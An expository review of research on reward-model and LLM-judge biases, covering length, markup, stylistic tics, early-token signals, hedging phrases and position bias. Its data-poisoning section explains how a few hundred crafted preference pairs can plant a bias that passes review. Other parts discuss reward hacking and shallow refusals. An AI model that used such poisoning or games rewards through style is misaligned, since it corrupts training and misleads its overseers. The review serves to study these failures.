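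In the original comparisons, the longer document won about as often when the gap in length was small as when it was large, which points towards bias. It won 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 66% in the quarter with the largest. If attorneys valued length for the analysis it brought, a lead of 1,000 words should have helped more than a lead of 200. They may instead have responded to which document was longer and much less to how much longer it was. But extra pages can also bring diminishing returns, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

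The preference for longer answers looks harder to defend in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse results on safety criteria. A reward model trained on such comparisons could predict them well and still score the more dangerous answer higher.

A cleaner test changes a response's length but not its content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, took pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite either response to match the other's length by adding or removing filler and redundant sentences. A classifier discarded rewrites that changed the meaning. They scored the new pairs with a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and counted a pair as length-biased if more than half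 of the rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47%) met this criterion.

The 47% figure shows that padding can change a reward model's choice even when the content stays the same. Differences in information don't explain these reversals, since the rewrites were meant to leave the information unchanged. In the other 53% of pairs, Kim and colleagues found that at most half of the rewrites reversed the choice. These percentages don't apply to preference data as a whole, because the sample contained only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer.

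### Whether the simulated judges favour length

The win rates in the length-only experiment come from language models, which may share the reward models' bias toward longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared judges of different sizes and found the strongest length bias in the smallest, Llama3-8B, which gave a markedly higher win rate to responses lengthened by copying and pasting. Llama3-70B behaved much like GPT-4. Some of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators ran on models older and weaker than GPT-4, so that panel probably favored longer responses.

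Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this objection and put more weight on the correlations, the bucket analysis and the accuracy figures, which don't involve the simulated judges. If the judges gave undeserved wins to long answers, ordinary PPO benefited too, since its WebGPT answers were almost twice as long as those of the policy trained on length alone. Such a bias would weaken the evidence for the learned reward model without making the length reward look worse by comparison.

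### Newer reward models

Llama-7B is much weaker than current models, and a better model might rely less on shortcuts. Size alone seems to help little, since a 13-billion-parameter reward model from the next Llama generation was only slightly more accurate on the same data. The problem also occurs without PPO. When Singhal and colleagues used DPO instead, the average WebGPT answer still grew from 100 tokens to 164.

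*One Bias After Another* ran the mathematics test described in the first section on five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Each model chose between an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise, averaging 171 words, or verbose, averaging 477. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer equally often whether it was concise or verbose.

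| Reward model | Correct when concise | Correct when verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was much longer than the incorrect one. The four newer models favor shorter answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Padding the correct solutions lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model from 81% to 56%.

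On open-ended prompts, the correlation between reward and length has mostly disappeared. Across 64 candidate answers to each prompt, the five models had a mean absolute correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and answers, but a gap this large probably reflects a real change.

When *One Bias After Another* pooled answers to many different prompts on the RewardBench2 benchmark, the correlations were higher, at 0.61 for DeBERTa, 0.37 for AllenAI's model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B. AllenAI's model therefore looks biased towards long answers by this measure but against them in the mathematics test. The mathematics test is better evidence of how the model responds to padding, because the pooled correlation also reflects the prompt and everything else that varies with length.

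Curation seems to matter more than the age of the model. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on part of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset Anthropic released in 2022. The chosen response was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. The Qwen model ranked 80.7% of those pairs correctly, but only 56.9% of the pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. For the Gemma model, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is below chance. The effect of length was close to linear up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the ideal correlation between length and reward is zero, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

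### Equal averages in the same dataset

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) reported that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, which seems to contradict the findings above. They described the length bias as consistent but modest.

Oprea and Bâra also used HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs on which Zhao and colleagues found a large gap in accuracy. The two results are compatible because an average offsets the wins of short answers against those of long ones, while a reward model learns from each comparison separately. For example, if the two responses in every pair differed by exactly 100 characters and the longer one won 58% of the time, the chosen response would be longer by an average of 58 − 42 = 16 characters, the same difference that Oprea and Bâra measured.

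The averages probably also include the conversation before the final reply, since the sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print contain it. This history is identical in the chosen and rejected versions, so it doesn't change the 16-character difference but makes it a smaller share of the average length. The replies themselves may be much shorter than 950 characters.

By the two-outcome calculation in the first section, if the longer answer is preferred in 58% of pairs, the policy at β = 0.1 still produces the longer answer 96% of the time.

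## Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to separate from content than length is. A longer answer usually contains more, but a program can strip the markup from a bold phrase and leave every word in place. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied length and six other features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries".

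They first counted how often each feature appears in the answers that humans and GPT-4 chose and rejected. The human choices come from LMSYS-Arena, about 50,000 comparisons by users of the public website Chatbot Arena. The GPT-4 choices come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Share of answers with | Humans: chosen | Humans: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
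|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| A list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| An exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| An affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| A link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| An emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Human choices slightly favor answers with emojis and links, as GPT-4's do, although Zhang and colleagues write that people don't share GPT-4's preference. If prompts that lead one model to write a list tend to lead another to do so, the figures for lists imply that the answer with a list won at least 58% of the human comparisons in which only one answer had a list. This imbalance is about as large as the one for length.

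These counts show only a correlation. Many of the 258 models in the AlpacaEval data are weak, and these may have both written worse answers and used less bold text.

### The same answer with and without markup

To test the effect of format itself, Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a formatting feature, removed it, and had each judge choose between the two versions. They made 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the win rate of the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win, so the rate would be 50% if the feature had no effect on a judge's choices.

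| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (writes a verdict) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise Llama-3 model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
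| ArmoRM (scores several qualities) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX, retrained) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

The judges disagree about emojis, but all except Zephyr favour bold text. Zephyr is a DPO-trained model, and its implicit reward favoured the plain version 62.5% of the time. GPT-4's figure for lists does not show that it called 53% of the pairs equal. It chose the list in 44.5% and the plain version in 2.5%.

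A small imbalance in the training data can accompany a strong preference in the reward model. In FsfairX's training data, 0.49% of chosen answers and 0.61% of rejected ones contained an emoji, yet the trained model rejected the version with the emoji 85% of the time. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training that targeted other biases, not format. Between the two models, the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

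Formatting can also reverse a comparison between two different answers. Two models gave the same correct figure when asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts with the sun 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous solution higher until Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other one in bold. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

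### Leaderboards

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted the same features in models near the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Google's Gemma-2-9B used bold text in 87% of its answers, and two versions with further preference training used it in 91% and 96%. GPT-4 judges this leaderboard, so a model could move up by formatting more, although the counts don't show how far.

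For a more direct estimate, Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with two reward models of their own, an ordinary one and one trained to keep bold text and lists out of its quality score. The ordinary one ranked Llama-3-8B sixth and GPT-4 Turbo eighth. With the adjusted one, all four Llama models fell by one to three places, the four systems built on GPT-4 or Claude rose by one to four, and GPT-4 Turbo overtook Llama-3-8B. Both rankings are separate from the public one. Both reward models were based on Llama, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this still favours Llama's answers.

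### Injecting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and kept the 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. They then deleted every example that contained bold text or a list. To this they added pairs of near-identical answers, marking the one with bold text or a list as chosen and the other as rejected, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the mixture. The numbers of pairs below are calculated from the percentages they report.

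| Pairs added | Share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Each column comes from separate runs in which the added pairs contained only that feature. About 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from chance to 71.5%. The preference for bold text reached a higher level but required more pairs.

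The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why so few pairs suffice. A reward model that ignores bold text gives both versions the same score, so the pair has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Because the two answers differ only in bold text, the model can reduce this loss only by scoring bold text higher. An ordinary pair differs in many ways at once, so the model learns much less from it about any one of them.

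The injection was easier because the filter had removed every pair that might have counteracted it, and because the test pairs were made by the same method as the injected ones. A few hundred pairs might have less effect in a dataset that already contains thousands of lists.

But ordinary data had at least as strong an effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without the filter or any injected pairs, it chose the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5%. Only about 3% of answers in the standard version of UltraFeedback contain bold text.

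### What the policy does with the preference

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to select answers and for training. They did best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B with a reward model trained on both kinds of injected pairs. Increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

This rise is modest compared with the earlier example of a reward model that responds to length alone. The reward model here evidently responded to other features too, and the policy may never have used bold for some prompts. The shares also rose with the reward model trained without injected pairs.

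Training had a larger effect. The starting policy was a version of Llama-3-8B that had no preference training and rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, it wrote five answers to each of the 60,000 prompts in a single pass, then learned from the best and worst answer to each. In iterative DPO, it went through the prompts in three rounds of 20,000, and the updated policy wrote new answers in each round. The reward model's training data contained 0.7% injected bold pairs and 1.4% injected list pairs, more than 1% in total. The last column shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

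| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

The gap between the two forms of DPO probably arises because the starting policy rarely uses bold text. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, five independent draws will include a bold answer for fewer than 2% of prompts. Offline DPO can reward only what those draws contain. In iterative DPO, the first round makes bold text more common, so the second has more bold answers to reward.

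The comparison lacks a run of iterative DPO with an uncontaminated reward model. The closest substitute is an earlier public model that had the same starting policy and settings but a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary preference data. That public model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than the policy trained on the injected preference did.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding examples to a training set to change what a model learns. Preference data is vulnerable because developers often combine public datasets, and a contributor to one of them could supply a few hundred pairs. As with the cues in SNLI, each injected pair would pass individual review, because both answers are acceptable and the choice between them looks like a matter of taste.

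Standard benchmarks would give little warning. In the experiment, iterative DPO raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.9% to 80.5% and barely changed the score on a coding test. The policy used more markup but otherwise looked like a normal improvement.

A preference for bold text does little harm in itself, but the same method might inject a preference for a feature with worse consequences. Zhang and colleagues tested only bold text and lists, which their base model already used often, so the experiment doesn't show that an unfamiliar feature would be equally easy to inject. Such a preference could also arise by accident, for instance if one group of annotators shared a house style.

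### RM-Bench

Pairs of responses that differ only in format show that a reward model responds to format, but not whether format can outweigh a mistake. The *RM-Bench* benchmark (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this.

They began with 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error, such as the claim that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement (it illustrates superposition). For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For harmful prompts, the correct response is a refusal, and the incorrect one comes from a model without safety training. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, the incorrect response is a needless refusal.

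GPT-4o then rewrote every response in two other styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for bold text, lists and headings. The first rewrite keeps the detail but removes the Markdown, and the second is a short summary. In chat, correct responses average 423 tokens in the original style, 351 without Markdown and 40 as summaries.

Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. These fall into three splits by which response has the richer style.

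| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On Easy pairs, the correct response has the richer style. On Normal pairs, the styles match, so style doesn't help identify the correct response. On Hard pairs, the incorrect response has the richer style. Random guessing scores 50% on all three.

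As a recent baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, so it chose the incorrect response in 57.6% of Hard pairs. Its accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, shows that it had information about correctness, but style outweighed that information on Hard pairs.

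A rough calculation gives the size of the two effects. Suppose that correctness adds c to the log-odds of choosing the correct response, and that style adds s on Easy pairs and subtracts s on Hard ones:

Easy: c + s = ln(0.876 / 0.124) = 1.96

Normal: c = ln(0.706 / 0.294) = 0.88

Hard: c − s = ln(0.424 / 0.576) = −0.31.

The Easy and Hard scores together give s = 1.13 and c = 0.83. This value of c is close to the 0.88 from the Normal pairs, so the simple model fits well. Accuracy on Hard pairs falls below chance when s is larger than c. The scores are averages over very different tasks, and the values will vary from pair to pair.

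A low Hard score can come from a strong response to style or from trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2024, scored 46.6% on Hard pairs overall, but only 28.4% on those in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code. The styles differ less in length in these two domains than in chat, so the model more likely scored low because it was bad at spotting wrong solutions. Its average over all pairings was 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code, compared with 95.7% in safety.

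Style bias varies between reward models and can be reduced. Another 2024 model, SOLAR-10.7B, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests a mild preference for plainer answers. Wang and colleagues cite newer reward models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, that are far more robust on RM-Bench. They also raised their own model's Hard score to 56.6% by reweighting its training data.

### When a preference for structure is an error

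A sequence of steps is easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph, and people voting in Chatbot Arena tend to prefer responses with lists.

The standard used earlier for length also applies to format, which may decide between two equally correct answers but shouldn't lift a wrong answer above a right one. The Gemma model's Hard score shows a clear error, but the win rates reported by Zhang and colleagues do not, because a judge that prefers the bold version of an otherwise identical answer may be breaking a tie in a reasonable way.

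The standard is still too lenient in one respect, because structure should suit the request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to choose a category for a headline, and both answers are "Arts & Culture". GPT-4 preferred the one in bold, although bold doesn't make anything easier to find in a three-word answer. A reward model that favours bold text in 95% of pairs probably doesn't distinguish the pairs where bold helps from those where it doesn't.

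Pairwise comparison also misses the effect of repetition, because annotators see only two answers at a time. A bold phrase can draw attention to the main point, but bold phrases lose this effect when a reader sees them throughout a hundred answers.

### The styles of particular models

Some stylistic preferences have no single marker such as an asterisk. *One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. For each response, it computed the text's per-byte probability under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that model. It then correlated these values with five reward models' scores for 4,800 responses.

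The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variance in the ranking of scores. The newer reward models were no better than the old DeBERTa model.

A policy could gain reward merely by sounding like a familiar model. The evidence for this is weaker than for bold text because nobody rewrote a response in another model's style while keeping its content fixed. If one model writes better answers than the rest, text typical of it will score higher because of the quality of those answers.

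Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which appeared seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. After controlling for length, responses containing the phrase had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen in one human-rated dataset and 1.24 times in another. The odds ratio was 1.09 in a dataset rated by GPT-4o and 0.99 in one rated by GPT-4.

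They also took sentences from papers and replaced the "rather than" clause with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. Four recent reward models preferred the original in 67% to 71% of cases. The replacement also changed the content, so the phrase may not explain all of this preference.

The habit becomes a problem only over a whole text. Two annotators, who also wrote the paper, found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying. The median paper has six uses, and at a rate of 11.5%, the chance that at least one of them annoys a reader is 1 − 0.885⁶ = 52%.

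Zamaraeva and colleagues' most direct test doesn't support their conjecture that preference training spreads the phrase. They had three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write papers from 46 abstracts of 2026 papers. The phrase appeared in 11 of the generated papers before preference training, 12 after it and 13 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Commercial models use it far more, but their training data is not public.

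According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced one such habit, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin", to a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The company had used the signal to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of the word rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

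OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company responded by retiring the "Nerdy" personality, removing the reward signal and filtering training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and creature words became more frequent again in that model, although it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

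## Preference signals concentrated at the start of a response

The preference signal is the information that distinguishes a chosen response from a rejected one. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Shallow Preference Signals* that it lies mostly near the start of a response, because models trained on the first half of each response did about as well as models trained on all of it.

They cut every chosen and rejected response to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%, then trained reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on the truncated responses. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. Language models wrote most of the text in three of the four datasets: the Skywork preference data, UltraFeedback and a mixture called RLHFlow. In the fourth, SHP, people wrote the answers and supplied the preferences.

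| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Keeping only the first half of each response changed accuracy by less than a point on three datasets and raised it by six points on RLHFlow. Qi and colleagues included SHP, whose responses were written by people, to test whether the preference signal is concentrated at the start simply because language models write one token after another. The human text showed the same pattern, so that explanation is unlikely.

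Separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following were also trained on UltraFeedback. Their average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. With only the first 10%, accuracy kept more than half of its full-response lead over guessing.

### Where the gains came from

RewardBench has four categories, and the gains from cutting the Skywork and RLHFlow data came almost entirely from one of them.

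| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, full | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| Skywork, first 40% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| RLHFlow, full | 95.5% | 45.2% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| RLHFlow, first 50% | 93.0% | 45.6% | 66.2% | 83.7% |

With the Skywork data, the reward model gained more than ten points on reasoning and lost more than ten on chat. The half-point improvement in the total depends on how RewardBench weights the categories. On an unweighted average of the four categories, the model trained on the full data scored higher, at 75.9% against 75.2%.

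The RLHFlow result is harder to dismiss. The 24-point rise on reasoning suggests that the reward model had learned, from the second half of those responses, a rule that fails on reasoning problems. That would be a shortcut in the later text, which is a different finding from a strong signal in the early text. Chance may also have contributed, since the published scores have no error bars.

The DPO experiment is a weak test because even training on the full responses hardly helped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 22.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval before training on the Skywork data, 23.9% after training on full responses and 24.2% after training on the first halves. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.5 points, as large as the gain from full responses. The gain is clearer in the length-adjusted win rate, which rose from 21.5% to 24.9% with full responses and 25.2% with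 first halves. Training on the first quarters slightly lowered both win rates.

### Length, quality or repetition

Cutting responses by percentage preserves their relative length. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the 40% versions have 120 and 80, so a rule that always picks the longer response gets the same pairs right before and after the cut. The full length can also be calculated from the fragment, because a 40% fragment of 120 tokens must come from a 300-token response. Someone who had read only the first 120 tokens of the response wouldn't know its full length.

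Length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy falls at the 25% cut even though that cut also preserves relative length. But length could account for part of the remaining accuracy, especially in datasets where longer answers are usually preferred.

An early signal may also be legitimate. If a response gives the wrong date in its first sentence, a reward model that scores it lower for that error has learned what the developer intended. The truncation experiments don't distinguish this from a preference for certain opening words.

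The signal may be repeated throughout the response rather than concentrated at the start. If a stronger model wrote the chosen response, its vocabulary and accuracy will probably show in any long passage. The first 40% would then be sufficient, but the last 40% might be too. Qi and colleagues always kept the beginning when they cut responses, so their accuracy figures can't show whether the signal is concentrated there.

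Qi and colleagues have a second line of evidence that does compare early and late tokens. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the earlier ones. The implicit reward in DPO is therefore a sum with one term per token, apart from a part that depends only on the prompt:

β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = β Σₜ ln(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

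One study measured the KL divergence between a DPO-trained version of Llama-3-8B and its reference model at each token position, using 1,000 instructions. The divergence was high for the first tokens and then fell. Having the DPO-trained model write only the first tokens and the reference model write the rest gave a higher reward than blending the two models throughout, for the same total divergence.

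These results show that DPO changed the start of the responses most, but they are weaker evidence of what people prefer. At each later position, both models continue a text that the trained policy began. Once the opening starts a numbered list, the reference model will also continue the list, and the two models will differ little. The later text can still matter a great deal to a reader even when it follows almost automatically from the opening, as it often does in refusals.

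### Experiments that would decide

The most informative control would train reward models on the middle or last 40% of each response. If these did as well as models trained on the first 40%, the signal would be spread throughout. A fragment from the middle lacks context, so a fair version might instead delete the same number of tokens at random. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies which words carry the signal and includes a random-deletion control, which helps separate the effect of losing the most frequent tokens from that of losing any tokens. With these frequent tokens removed from HH-RLHF responses, a reward model still agreed with the human labels 61.4% of the time.

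To rule out length as a cue, both responses should be cut to the same number of tokens, such as the first 50. Pairs in which either response ends before the cutoff should be excluded, because a complete response next to a truncated one shows which was shorter.

Truncation like this can also make the two inputs in a pair identical. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that 649 of 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, 615 of them because truncation had removed the final replies, the only text that differed. The evaluation had counted all 649 as errors. Qi and colleagues truncated only the responses, so they avoided this mistake, but two short responses can still have the same first quarter.

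To separate quality from wording, an experimenter could rewrite the first sentence of a rejected response in the style of the chosen one, leave its claims unchanged, and check whether the reward model's score changes. Human raters could also judge the truncated responses. If people who read only the first 40% pick the chosen response as often as the reward model does, the early signal may well be quality that is already visible in the opening.

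*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) finds that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores partway through a response and meaningful ones only near its end. This is compatible with preference signals being concentrated at the start. Ordinary training uses only the score at the end, so it doesn't teach the model to produce sensible scores earlier, even if the early text contains enough information for them. The paper proposes training the score after k tokens to equal the expected final score given those tokens. Each new token would then raise or lower the score by a definite amount, and a developer could measure how much of the final score the opening had determined.

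### Phrases that reverse a ranking

*One Bias After Another* tested an edit similar to the one described above, adding an expression of doubt before an otherwise unchanged answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, the accuracy of five reward models in choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

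It is reasonable to penalize hedging a correct answer somewhat, because a direct answer is more useful. But on multiple-choice school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong in the same way, it chose the hedged one 0.7% of the time, even though hedging improves a wrong answer. A policy trained against such a model would learn to sound certain.

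Phrases at the end of a response can have as large an effect as those at the start. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) appended a stock warning to the better response in a pair and a stock endorsement to the worse one. It used only pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly, and tried up to five combinations of phrases on each. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly before the change and the share of those that at least one combination reversed. The harmlessness pairs come from HH-RLHF, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model can tell truthful answers from false ones.

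| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct before | Reversed | TruthfulQA: correct before | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 23.9% |

The reward models date from 2023 to 2025, and another research group had poisoned the last one to study hidden triggers. On both datasets, the model that was most accurate before the change had the fewest reversals, and the least accurate had the most. Weak models may rank many pairs correctly by only a small margin, which almost any added phrase could overturn. The 99.4% for Beaver-7B applies only to the roughly one in seven pairs that it ranked correctly before the change.

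Trying five combinations also raises the reversal rates. If each combination had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 41% of the time. The experiment also assumes that people would keep their original ranking, which is plausible when the added phrase is an unsupported endorsement but less so when a correct answer ends with a statement that it is dangerous. Even with these reservations, a reversal rate of a third in recent models is high for phrases that add no information about the question. It also shows that the end of a response affects reward model scores.

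### A stock opening learned in training

A policy can learn to use a rewarded phrase even if nobody inserted it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of many sizes on scenarios where an assistant has unwelcome information and can disclose or conceal it. They trained a reward model on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy. They had GPT-4o check batches of the resulting responses for templates and other unnatural regularities.

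The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every response with "Unfortunately" and usually went on to say that it had to inform the user of something. Many of these responses were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earns a high reward regardless of content. The smallest Llama model tended to end its responses by offering more information. Such patterns were generally milder in larger models, though the trend was noisier for Qwen.

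"Unfortunately" is a natural way to start disclosing bad news, and these prompts nearly always contain bad news. Truthful replies in the training data may therefore have used it more often than deceptive ones, which would make it a dataset artifact like "sleeping" in SNLI. In one published example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model opened with the same word before and after reinforcement learning, so the reward may not be the only cause. Scoring the same responses with and without the opening would show whether the word itself raises the reward model's score.

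### The order of two answers

The order of two answers can also sway a judge's choice between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which is consistent with chance.

The position a judge favors can change from one study to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the pairs on which a model picked the same position twice. GPT-4o-mini picked the second position on 273 pairs and the first on 27, the opposite of its tendency in the other study. Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second on 794 pairs and the first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, picking the second on 68 and the first on 38.

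Long answers can make position bias severe. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset when the two answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself on 50%. The bias is only mild in other set-ups. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge ranked five responses at once, and a response's chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. With no position bias, it would be 20%.

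A common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a win only if the verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This discards a lot of data when the judge is inconsistent. At an inconsistency rate of 78.7%, only about one pair in five would produce a winner. Randomizing the order requires one judgment per pair instead of two and keeps every pair, but it turns the bias into noise in the labels.

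A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so its scores can't be directly affected by the order of two responses, though they can be affected by the order of options inside a prompt. *One Bias After Another* listed possible answers to school mathematics problems in the prompt and found that Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the difference was only 1.8 points.

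Order bias in a judge can still reach a reward model through the labels. If a developer always shows one model's answers first to a judge that favours the first position, the labels will favour that model's answers. A reward model can then fit the labels by learning those answers' usual length, markup and opening words.

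## Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals are often recognizable from their opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI safety benchmark. The model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

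Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly makes the model open with a refusal and changes little in the rest of the response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

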